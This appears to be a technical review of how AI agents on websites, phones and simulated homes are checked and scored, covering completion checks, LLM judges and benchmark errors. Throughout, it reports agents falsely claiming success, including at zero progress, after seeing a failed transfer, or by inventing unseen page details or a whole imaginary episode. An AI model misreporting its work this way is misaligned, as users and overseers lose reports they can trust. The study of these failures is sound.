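To find where a run went wrong, Chung and colleagues compare it with a successful run of the same task. They look for the last state the two runs share, with the same position on the site and the same details shown so far, then compare what each agent did next.

Suppose the task is to put a bag from a particular seller in the cart, and both agents have reached the same page.

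| Type of error | The successful agent's next action | The failing agent's next action |
|---|---|---|
| Premature commit | Opens a bag's page to check the seller | Adds a bag to the cart |
| Delayed commit | Adds the right bag to the cart | Keeps looking at other bags |
| Wrong branch | Opens the right bag's page | Opens a decoy's page |

When an agent commits prematurely, the rest of the successful run shows which actions it skipped. All the agents most often skipped opening an item's page or moving to another part of the site. Searches made up only 1–3% of the missing actions for the two strongest agents but 10–16% for the three smallest, so the smallest agents sometimes acted without looking for candidates.

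In one such failure, UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first plausible dress and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty information. In its reasoning, it wrote that the dress came "with a two-year warranty", although it had never seen that information. A note or checklist mark based on this reasoning would have recorded the constraint as met.

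Agents most often entered a wrong branch by opening the wrong item, which accounted for 33–79% of wrong branches, depending on the agent. This mistake is less serious because an agent that reads the page can go back.

The method has two weaknesses. Two agents that reach the same state had the chance to see the same details, but one may not have remembered them, so a premature commit may come from poor memory as well as a missing check. The successful run may also include unnecessary steps. In another example, UI-TARS had to find a camping product weighing 0.3 pounds. The first product it opened had the right weight, but the agent checked two more before returning to buy the first. Chung and colleagues praise this as thorough exploration, but the task had only one correct answer and the agent had already found it. If they compared a failed run with this one, they could count the two extra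 visits as steps the failing agent should have taken.

### How often agents falsely report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false reports in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. The agents changed bookings and orders by calling software functions rather than using a browser. The benchmark then compared the final database with the correct result. The table shows how the agents ended the runs that failed.

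| Domain | Failed runs | Falsely reported success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failures. Across all runs of the airline and retail tasks, about one in ten ended with a false report.

These labels were based on word patterns in the last message. For example, "successfully" counted towards a false report and "I cannot" towards an honest failure. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. The honest group also includes runs that ended with messages such as "shall I proceed?", so the agent did not give up in every run in that group.

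The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's long reasoning didn't help, because it consisted of arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check and change the phone's state. Advani suggests that this second observer discourages false reports. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it has just 15 false reports, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference.

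Advani found a higher rate, 75.8%, in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps. This figure covers only failures in which the agent stated whether it had succeeded, and it comes from older models such as GPT-4o. Agents that falsely reported success typically read a lot of data and then declared the task finished without changing anything.

The closest figure for browsers is 75% of classified failures, from Yin and colleagues' tests on altered websites. Some of those runs involved false confirmations, so the rate on ordinary sites could be quite different.

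### Reporting success without any progress

An agent that falsely reports that it has finished may have been nearly done and missed one constraint, or it may have barely started. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents had got. It tested embodied agents, which move around simulated homes and handle objects, so the results may not carry over to browsers.

The benchmark has 1,000 episodes with tasks such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agent sees only what is in front of it and receives no message when an action works. It has to end each episode with a report, which a program compares with the true state of the home. The program calculates two scores:

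- W is the share of episodes in which the home is in the right state at the end.
- B is the share in which the home is in the right state and the agent also reports it correctly.

The gap, W − B, measures how often an agent did the work but failed to report it properly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W (40.4% and 39.9%), but B was 37.1% for Doubao and only 17.4% for InternVL, mainly because InternVL often ran out of steps before reporting.

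A small gap doesn't mean an agent's reports are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points, but it made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. It reached the right state in only a quarter of all episodes, so it had few successes to misreport.

For each of the ten main models, between 65% and 88% of the false reports of success came at zero progress, meaning that the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed any relevant object. False reports were rare or absent when the agent was more than three quarters of the way there. Chen, Fang and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the situation, or may use the report to end the episode whatever has happened.

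A web checklist should catch failures like these easily, because every item would still be pending. The Brooks Camp run cut off at step 6 is harder to catch, since the agent had finished most of the work. Most of the household tasks have a single goal, unlike a booking with a date, a place and a group size, so they can't show how often an agent stops with just one constraint missing.

### Four completion checks

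A completion check runs before the system lets an agent stop. The table lists four such checks, from weakest to strongest, and applies each to the agent that stops after step 6.

| Check | Does it stop the agent? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it has finished | No | Any error the agent hasn't noticed |
| Every checklist item is completed | Only if an item covers the group size and its status is right | Missing items and wrong marks |
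| The evidence is on the current page, with the filters still applied | Only if the agent notices that the group size isn't set | Changes that the page shows but the site hasn't stored |
| A separate program checks the site's state | Yes, if its condition includes the group size | Anything outside that condition |

Avenir-Web relies on the agent to judge when it has finished. Under the prompt published by Li and colleagues, the model should end with status "success" when it has achieved its objectives. The model can see the checklist, but the prompt doesn't require it to complete every item first.

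Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, measured how unreliable an agent's claims can be. They gave seven models two tasks on a live data service that stores files at several sites. One was to copy a file to a particular site, and the other was to delete a file from every site. Changes take time to spread through the service, so a program watched the files for 30 seconds to check whether each task had succeeded.

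The researchers then compared four simpler ways of deciding whether the task was done. The agents copied the file in time in 33 of 56 runs and deleted it in time in 40 of 56.

| Basis for the decision | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
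| A model reading the agent's transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Agents falsely reported 21 copies as complete, 20 of them after checking something. In six cases, the agent saw that nothing had arrived but still reported success. In five, it took the successful start of the transfer as proof of arrival, and in four, it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. Telling an agent to check its work isn't enough if it checks the wrong thing or ignores the result.

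### Requiring a completed checklist

A system could prevent the agent from stopping until every checklist item is marked "completed", but this rule would fail if an item were missing or a mark were out of date.

The rule could also have blocked the successful Brooks Camp run at step 10, when Avenir-Web's checklist may not yet have recorded one item that was already complete on the page. A better rule would re-check every item when the agent asks to stop and block the stop only if an item still fails.

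In an additional test, Orzechowski and colleagues gave agents the exact target, the condition for success and the deadline, and told them to keep checking. The agents failed in 8 of 56 runs, compared with 23 of 56 without this information. But they still reported the task as complete in six of the eight failed runs. A good checklist may therefore help agents avoid errors while they work more than it helps them notice errors when they decide to stop.

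### Evidence on the current page

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a contest in which agents answer questions using live websites. The agent may finish only when the answer is visible in the current screenshot and the filters are still applied. It must use only what it has seen during the session, and it can submit an empty answer if it can't reach the information.

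These rules address failures in earlier versions. In one, the agent encountered a CAPTCHA and answered from memory. In another, the model wrote an entire imaginary episode in a single reply, including the website's responses, and the system submitted the final answer from that episode at step 1. The system now keeps only the first action in each reply.

Requiring the filters to be in place when the agent answers protects against a common error. An agent might filter a table by year, find the right row, then click something that resets the year. The table would still show a plausible number, but for a different year. Under this requirement, the agent would have to reapply the filter before answering.

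The rule works less well when the evidence is on several pages. An agent comparing two bags can't show both sellers on one product page, so it would need notes on the first seller and the open page for the second.

The rule is also only an instruction in the prompt, so the same model that decides when to finish has to apply it. Han didn't test the rule separately from the agent's other features, but he did test a related check, in which the agent reads a value from the page's text before submitting it. The agent used this check in five of six tasks chosen for the test, but the check corrected none of them. The agent often searched for a short label that appeared in many places, in one case 124. Han plans to add a separate model that is given only the task, the final screenshot and the proposed answer.

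### Completion contracts

The strongest check takes the decision to stop away from the agent. In Orzechowski and colleagues' version, called a completion contract, an operator fills in a template before the agent starts, with the condition for success, the deadline and what to do if the agent misses it. The agent can't make the condition easier to meet because it doesn't write it.

A separate program then reads the state of the service every three seconds until the deadline. It reaches one of three verdicts:

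- "Fulfilled" means that the program saw the condition hold in time.
- "Violated" means that it could read the state but didn't see the condition hold.
- "NotDetermined" means that it couldn't get enough information to decide.

The system accepts the task as complete only after a "Fulfilled" verdict. After a failure, it checks the cause. If the agent never requested the transfer or named the wrong site, the system runs the agent again with the correct target. If the request was right but the service is slow, the system waits and checks again.

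The researchers tested this in 112 new copying runs and deliberately slowed the transfer in half of them. The system accepted 109 runs, and later observations contradicted none of those decisions. It ended the other three as unverified. All 56 runs at normal speed eventually succeeded, though 29 had failed at the first attempt. So the system both blocked false reports and gave agents a chance to correct their mistakes.

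A contract checks only what its condition specifies. The contract for copying a file compares only file sizes, so a damaged file of the right size would pass.

Contracts also need a reliable way to read the site's state, which most web agents don't have. For a booking, a program could open the user's reservations page in a separate session and compare the place, date and group size with the request. An availability search stores nothing, so the program would have to repeat the search with the same three values and compare the results. These tests included neither method and covered one data service and no websites.

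### Carrying on after the task is done

An agent can also fail by continuing after the task is complete, which *Diagnosing with Insights* calls a "termination miss". A delayed commit on WebStep is slightly different, because the agent has found the right item but hasn't yet acted on it.

Agents that miss the right moment to act differ in what they do next. On WebStep, Fara and GUI-Owl spent 48% of their remaining actions moving around the site, while OpenAI's agent mostly opened more items (64%) or searched again (32%), as if it still needed evidence. A record of the candidates it has already confirmed might help such an agent more than another reminder of the goal.

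In the simulated homes, InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it ran out of steps without reporting success. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were attempts to move around. When models correctly reported success, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal.

Extra steps on a website are riskier when they can change something. An agent that has placed an order but doesn't recognize the confirmation might place it again. An agent that has found availability for the right date might change the date and then report the new results.

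Simple limits can contain the damage from a bad run, but they may also end a good one. WebFovea stops after 80 steps or 30 minutes. Han tried ending an episode after six steps without a visible change, but the rule rescued no tasks and stopped one that would have succeeded, so he removed it. An older rule ended any episode after ten scrolls in a row, which cut off an agent that was reading a long table. The new version ends the episode only if the page has also stopped changing.

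Warnings were no more effective. Han added a message telling the agent when an action had changed nothing. In ten tasks where the agent was stuck, it acknowledged the messages in its reasoning but kept repeating the same actions, and it completed none of the tasks. He therefore had the program limit particular actions, such as allowing only two page reloads per task.

### The cost of strict checks

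A strict check can reject finished work. The model that read transcripts in the data-service test accepted no failed tasks, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successful copies or any of the 40 successful deletions. An agent that had to satisfy it would have kept working on tasks it had already completed.

Preventing false reports doesn't necessarily lead to more completed tasks either. In a further test in the simulated homes, Chen, Fang and colleagues told the agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it ran out of steps more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13 points from the same information.

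The completion contracts added relatively little to the cost of model use. Spending rose by 5% to 17%, including repeated attempts, for the two Claude models whose bills the researchers could measure. The program also had to query the service about 32 times for each copy at normal speed, which could be too many for a public website that limits automated visits.

How the system responds to a rejection matters as much as the check itself. Always running the agent again would have meant rerunning it in 52 copying runs that needed only more time. That is usually harmless for a file transfer, but repeating a purchase may charge the user twice. When a web agent can't confirm a booking, the system should first look for it in the user's account, and ask the user before trying to book again.

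## Judging whether every constraint was met

A completion check runs while the agent can still correct a mistake, whereas a judge (a program, a model or a person) scores the episode after it ends. Developers use these scores to compare agents and select training examples, so a judge that overlooks constraints can make an agent that fails to meet them look good.

### Why the last page isn't enough

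The simplest judge looks only at the final screenshot. In an example from *Back to Basics*, the agent Fara1.5-4B had to limit a map site's search to places rated at least 4.0 stars, then find a café called Cedar Cup Coffee. It opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any". A judge that saw only the café's page would have no reason to fail the run.

The agent's closing message is unreliable too. In the search for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed a car in California, but its message still described the results as cars near Kentwood. Xue and colleagues found that false claims like this were a main reason the judge supplied with the WebVoyager benchmark marked failed runs as successful.

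Showing the judge every screenshot can overload it, because Operator's episodes often had more than 100 screenshots. The table shows how often the verdicts of three judges, all using the model o4-mini, matched people's.

| Judge | Main evidence | Agreement, average (%) | Agreement, Operator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| WebVoyager's judge | All screenshots and the closing message | 78.7 | 78.3 |
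| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and the list of actions | 85.7 | 83.7 |

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It works in three steps:

1. A model extracts key points, the requirements that the task states explicitly. Words such as "cheapest" become a requirement to sort or filter.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates it from 1 to 5 for how much it reveals about the key points. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
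3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

WebJudge never reads the agent's closing message. Its instructions for the last step are strict about ranges, so a filter for under $25 fails if the user asked for under $50, even though every result would meet the user's limit. An empty result doesn't count against an agent that took the right actions, which matters for tasks like the Brooks Camp one.

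For that task, the key points would be the place, the group of four and next Saturday. The screenshot after step 6 might get a high rating because it shows availability, although the agent hadn't yet set the group size. The judge would need the later screenshots to see the corrected form. It would also have trouble checking "next Saturday", because WebJudge's prompts have no field for the date of the run.

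Rating every screenshot costs money. In *Back to Basics*, judging 280 episodes of up to 100 steps each cost $92, or about 33 cents per episode.

### What 85.7% agreement means

Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every episode, with a third settling disagreements. The table compares those labels with WebJudge's verdicts on 300 tasks per agent.

| Agent | Success according to people (%) | Success according to WebJudge (%) | Agreement (%) |
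|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 |

The success rates differ by only 3.8 points on average, even though 85.7% agreement on 300 tasks means about 43 wrong verdicts per agent. The gap is smaller than the error rate because episodes wrongly passed and episodes wrongly failed offset each other in the success rate.

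WebJudge's errors cancel out more for some agents than for others. The figures imply that it wrongly failed about 40 of Claude Computer Use 3.7's episodes and wrongly passed 13, which lowered the agent's score by 9 points. For Operator, it wrongly failed about 29 and wrongly passed about 20, which lowered the score by only 3 points. As a result, WebJudge put Operator 11 points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7, while people put it 5 points ahead. WebJudge also reversed the order of Browser Use and Agent-E, which were two points apart.

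Even a judge with no bias would struggle to distinguish agents with similar success rates. Suppose each of the 43 errors were equally likely to pass a failure or fail a success. Judging errors alone would then give each success rate a standard error of √43 / 300, or about 2.2 points. The difference between two agents would have a standard error of √86 / 300, or about 3.1 points, so the measured difference could easily be off by as much as 6. Without human labels, a lead of two or three points would be weak evidence that one agent is better.

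Rerunning the judge doesn't remove this problem. When Xue and colleagues ran a GPT-4o version of WebJudge three times, the success rates had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points, but that version overrated all six agents, by 7.8 points on average.

People don't always agree with one another either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave phone episodes the same verdict 88.4% of the time. Some of WebJudge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the human labels.

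### Strict on one test, lenient on another

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, which has 1,302 expert-labeled episodes from five other benchmarks. With o4-mini, 82.0% of the episodes WebJudge passed were real successes, but it passed only 47.8% of the real successes. This strictness can hide differences between agents. On the WebArena episodes, the experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 55.1% and GPT-4o 42.3%, a gap of 12.8 points. WebJudge gave them 33.3% and 32.1%, a gap of 1.2 points.

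Rosset and colleagues found the opposite problem when they tested WebJudge on two sets of episodes by the agent Fara-7B. The first set has 106 episodes from Online-Mind2Web, and the second has 140 from WebTailBench, another live-web benchmark. The table includes their own scoring program, the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Episodes | Agreement with people (%) | Failures wrongly passed (%) | Successes wrongly failed (%) |
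|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web | 64 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | Online-Mind2Web | 74 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | Online-Mind2Web | 88 | 8 | 31 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | WebTailBench | 72 | 22 | 33 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | WebTailBench | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | WebTailBench | 81 | 1 | 32 |

Different definitions of success probably explain part of the reversal. Rosset and colleagues fail an episode if the agent adds something the user didn't ask for, such as a warranty. When they reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench episodes that the experts had labeled successful, they rejected eight.

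The Universal Verifier's developers attribute its advantage to how it selects screenshots. WebJudge rates how useful each screenshot is for the whole task, while the Universal Verifier rates it separately for each criterion and keeps the best evidence for each one. A screenshot of a guest counter might seem unimportant overall but be the only proof of the group size.

The comparison may favor the program, because its developers used the WebTailBench episodes while building it, and the people who labeled the Online-Mind2Web episodes saw its criteria before labeling. After reading the program's reasoning, these annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from success to failure. They had apparently missed some failures, although the reasoning may also have led them to change correct verdicts.

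### Scoring from the stored data

Researchers who control the software can score an episode from the data the software stores, as WebStep does. DataScope, the phone benchmark in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, does this across 14 apps. The hardest version of one calendar task has 36 target entries and 100 distractors, which are similar entries that the agent must leave alone.

Pass or fail gives the same zero to an agent that missed one entry and an agent that did nothing, so DataScope adds two scores. App-Progress is the share of the required apps in which the agent completed every required operation. Scope-F1 measures whether the agent changed the right data and nothing else. For each app,

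F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

- TP (true positives) is the number of required changes the agent made correctly.
- FP (false positives) is the number of changes it should not have made, including wrong values.
- FN (false negatives) is the number of required changes that are missing.

Scope-F1 is the average of F over every app that the task required or the agent changed.

Suppose a user wants four March expenses added to a tracker and one reminder added to a calendar. The agent adds three of the expenses, misses the fourth, enters a hotel bill from February by mistake and sets the reminder correctly. Counting each expense as one change, the scores are:

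| App | TP | FP | FN | F | All required work done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 | no |
| Calendar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |

Scope-F1 is 0.875, App-Progress is 0.5 and the task fails. If the agent had also deleted a contact, the contacts app would have an F of 0, and Scope-F1 would drop to about 0.58. App-Progress would stay at 0.5, because it doesn't count unwanted changes. A score of 0.875 is high for an expense record with one item missing and one that doesn't belong, so Scope-F1 is best read alongside the pass-or-fail result.

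As distractors rose from 1.39 to 3.22 per target, App-Progress for the agent that planned with GPT-5.2 fell from 35.4% to 9.3%, and the agent's success rate fell from 18.8% to 3.1%.

Scoring programs can contain errors, so DataScope's developers tested each one on constructed end states, such as one with a missing entry or a wrong value, and corrected any that gave the wrong score. *Back to Basics* shows that such tests can be too easy. Its scoring programs were right in 98.9% of 549 test cases built from human demonstrations, but their accuracy was 88.9% in an audit of real agent episodes. One faulty check let an agent join a meeting without the required passcode.

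The websites in *Back to Basics* also log every request the browser sends. A program can use this log to confirm that an agent set a filter, even though filtering changes no stored data. The same method would work for an availability search like the one at Brooks Camp, but normally only the site's operator has such a log.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models labeled every episode, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every one the models disagreed on.

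| Benchmark | Failures audited | Successful but scored as failed | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%; 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the scoring program rejected its answer. An AssistantBench agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

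These errors can noticeably change a score. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the audit's average rates apply to its 40 failures, about four of those were actually successes and two were impossible tasks. Its corrected success rate would be about 65%, assuming all its passes were correct.

The audit covered only failures, so it didn't test that assumption. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked the passes on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and found no wrong ones. It also describes a correct image that failed because the agent named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", while the scoring program accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

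Auditors find more of these errors when they have the screenshots. With them, the two models that Dong and colleagues used found 14 and 10 episodes wrongly marked as failures, compared with only 8 and 6 without them.

### Tasks that expire

A task can become impossible when its date passes. WebVoyager includes hotel and flight searches for 2023 and 2024, so *Back to Basics* moved the dates in 64 Booking and Google Flights tasks forward by three years, keeping the month, day and length of stay. The weekday still changes, which can affect the available flights. For instance, 20 December was a Wednesday in 2023 but is a Sunday in 2026.

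The researchers also removed 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were impossible, outdated or on a site that blocked their browser. The same agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks. The researchers warn against comparing scores from the two sets.

According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the company Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which loosened the constraint the task was supposed to test.

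Some benchmarks come with an estimate of how long their tasks should stay valid. The WebTailBench tasks in *Fara-7B* (2025) were designed to last until at least the end of November 2025. Some of them use relative dates such as "next Tuesday", which don't expire but refer to different dates depending on when the agent is tested.

Late judging can also lower a score. *EverydayBench* checks an agent's claims against the live pages it cites. When its researchers rejudged the same saved results, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, as the pages changed. New runs 30 days apart showed no such decline. Reference answers go out of date as well. In 13 of 100 public tasks that Han examined, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. He recommends storing each answer with a timestamped screenshot.

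### Scoring one episode

The following procedure combines the safeguards above:

1. Write one criterion for each constraint, using only the request. Do this before looking at the episode, and convert relative dates using the date of the run.
2. Check that the task was possible on that date. If a CAPTCHA or a missing feature made it impossible, label the task broken and don't count it as the agent's failure.
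3. For each criterion, choose the best evidence available. Stored data is better than a screenshot, and a screenshot is better than the agent's description.
4. Find the last evidence for each value, and check that no later action or page reload changed it.
5. Mark each criterion as met, not met or unknown. A page that won't load is a reason for "unknown".
6. Look for changes that the user didn't request.
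7. Compare the closing message with the evidence.
8. Pass the episode only if every criterion is met and steps 6 and 7 reveal no problem. If the only obstacle is an unknown criterion, report the episode as undecided.
9. Save the evidence with its date, so that someone else can check the verdict after the site changes.

The table applies the procedure to the published Brooks Camp run.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
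|---|---|---|
| The permit is for Brooks Camp | The page opened at step 2 | met |
| The date is next Saturday | The form shows the 31st, but the trace doesn't give the date of the run | unknown |
| The group size is four | The form after step 9 | met |
| The availability matches the date and group size in the form | The grid updated after the agent set the group size | met |
| The agent made no unrequested changes | It never submitted a booking | met |
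| The answer matches the page | Both show no availability | met |

The episode is undecided by this standard, although Avenir-Web ended it with the status "success". The date of the run would probably settle it.

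## How much checklists and memory help

Li and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Avenir-Web completed 53.7% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks with Gemini 3 Pro. SeeAct, the best earlier open-source agent in their comparison, completed 30.0%. But SeeAct ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so part of the gap must come from the newer model. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web suggests how large that part could be. SeeAct, which has neither a checklist nor a running summary, scores 42.3% there with GPT-5, about 12 points higher than with GPT-4o.

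The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The first three agents are commercial.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutori's Navigator | 84.0 | 62.2 | 48.7 | 64.7 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 73.5 | 59.4 | 39.2 | 58.3 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1 | 55.2 | 45.9 | 57.3 |
| Avenir-Web, Gemini 3 Pro | 74.1 | 54.6 | 30.3 | 53.7 |
| SeeAct, GPT-4o | 51.8 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 30.0 |
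| Avenir-Web, Qwen-3-VL-8B | 42.0 | 23.8 | 11.8 | 25.7 |

Avenir-Web matches Operator on easy tasks but trails it by 9 points on hard ones. If its checklist and memory helped most in long episodes, we would expect it to compare better on hard tasks than on easy ones, although the two agents also use different models. Avenir-Web was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't solve CAPTCHAs, and in its best run, websites blocked 31 of the 300 tasks before it could act. If that run produced the 53.7% success rate, the agent completed about 60% of the tasks it could start.

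### A difference of two tasks

To measure what each component contributes, Li and colleagues removed one at a time and tested each version on 50 of the tasks, using the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

| Version | Success (%) | Tasks completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48 | 24 |
| No checklist | 44 | 22 |
| Five-step window instead of the running summary | 42 | 21 |
| Without its combined method of locating page elements | 40 | 20 |
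| Full history instead of the running summary | 36 | 18 |
| No plan based on the site's help pages | 36 | 18 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these results confirm the need for the checklist, but the checklist accounts for a difference of only two tasks. The standard error of a 48% success rate on 50 tasks is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50), or about 7 points. The standard error of the difference between two versions tested on separate tasks would be about 10 points.

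Giving every version the same 50 tasks makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to show that the checklist helps. In the best case for the checklist, removing it made two tasks fail and changed no other results. Even if the checklist had no effect, two changed results would go the same way half the time. The judge adds more uncertainty. It agrees with people 85.7% of the time, so about seven of its 50 verdicts for each version are probably wrong.

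The evidence against keeping the full history is stronger, because that version completed six fewer tasks. If only those six results changed, they would all go the same way by chance about 3% of the time. But live websites vary between runs, so some results probably changed the other way. If eight tasks were lost and two gained, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

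Measuring an effect of 4 points takes far more data. If each version ran on separate tasks, each would need about 1,250 tasks, four times the size of the benchmark, to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2 points. Running the versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, as long as few results changed at random between runs.

### Charging an agent for its memory

*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* more directly compares ways of storing information. A phone agent that used GPT-5 to plan its actions did better with ATMem's structured record than with plain notes or the full history. The planner and the system that located buttons stayed the same, so the format of the memory is the most likely explanation.

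The paper also trained small models to decide when a record is worth keeping. They first imitated 21,713 steps from successful episodes by a stronger agent. Then they practiced through reinforcement learning, attempting each task 16 times, with the record available in half the attempts and hidden in the other half. Each attempt earned a reward:

R = V − αzρ

- V is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.
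- α sets the price of using the record.
- z is 1 if the record was available and 0 if it was hidden.
- ρ is the share of steps at which the agent's record contained anything.

The table applies the formula to five attempts, with α set to 0.1 for illustration.

| Attempt | V | z | ρ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, using the record at half the steps | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds, leaving the available record empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
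| Succeeds with the record hidden | 1 | 0 | no charge | 1.00 |
| Fails, using the record at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Fails with the record hidden | 0 | 0 | no charge | 0.00 |

Training compares each reward with the average for the same task. When every attempt succeeds, those that left the record empty score slightly above average, so the agent learns not to use it on such tasks. When the record decides whether an attempt succeeds, its benefit far outweighs the penalty for using it. Using the record increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than αρ. In this example, that threshold is 5 percentage points for an agent that uses the record at half the steps.

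When the record was hidden, the agent still had its earlier actions, observations and reasoning. The comparison therefore measures what a structured record adds to that history, which is less than the value of having any memory at all.

### What the training achieved

The next table shows the 8B model's results on two phone benchmarks, AndroidWorld and the harder MobileWorld. "Record used" is the percentage of tasks in which the agent wrote anything in its record.

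| Training | AndroidWorld success (%) | Record used (%) | MobileWorld success (%) | Record used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | – | 9.4 | – |
| Imitation | 70.7 | 48.2 | 17.2 | 49.6 |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 45.7 | 20.7 | 44.7 |
| Imitation, then learning with the memory charge | 76.6 | 31.9 | 23.3 | 30.1 |

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for using memory raised success on AndroidWorld from 70.7% to 76.6%, while the share of tasks on which the agent used its memory record fell from 48.2% to 31.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 4.1 of those 5.9 points. The remaining 1.8 points amount to about two of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, a difference as small as the one in Avenir-Web's checklist test. The fall in memory use is better supported because it is much larger and appears on both benchmarks. The agent had learned by imitation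 to keep a record on about half its tasks, and it could drop many of those records without doing worse.

The table can't show how much the record contributes, because all the trained models learned with one. The 23.1-point gain from imitation also reflects everything else the model copied from a stronger agent. The rewards during training are better evidence. Through most of the training, attempts succeeded more often with the record available than without it, even after the agent had become selective about using it. The gap was larger early on, when the agent used the record more widely.

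On DataScope, the trained 8B agent completed 5 of 96 tasks and the best comparable agent completed 2. The system that planned with GPT-5.2 completed only 9, so agents failed more than 90% of the tasks even with a record or a better model.

### Remembering without a memory module

*OpenWebRL* describes a web agent with no separate memory module. Its prompt contains the request, all its earlier reasoning and actions, short text messages about what each action did, and only the latest screenshot. The 4B version completed 67.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks after reinforcement learning, up from 32.0% before any training.

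The paper tested this simple form of memory by training versions of the agent with different prompts. Each version was trained on episodes of up to 15 steps. The table shows their success rates.

| What the prompt contains | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) | DeepShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Two recent screenshots instead of one | 68.2 | 65.3 | 59.3 |
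| No messages about what each action did | 64.9 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| No earlier reasoning | 55.5 | 41.3 | 54.7 |

Removing the earlier reasoning lowered the score on Online-Mind2Web by 23.7 points, or 71 of 300 tasks, which is far too large a drop to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks. This is much stronger evidence that an agent needs a record of what it has done than Avenir-Web's test provides. But every version started from a model that had learned to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the missing record.

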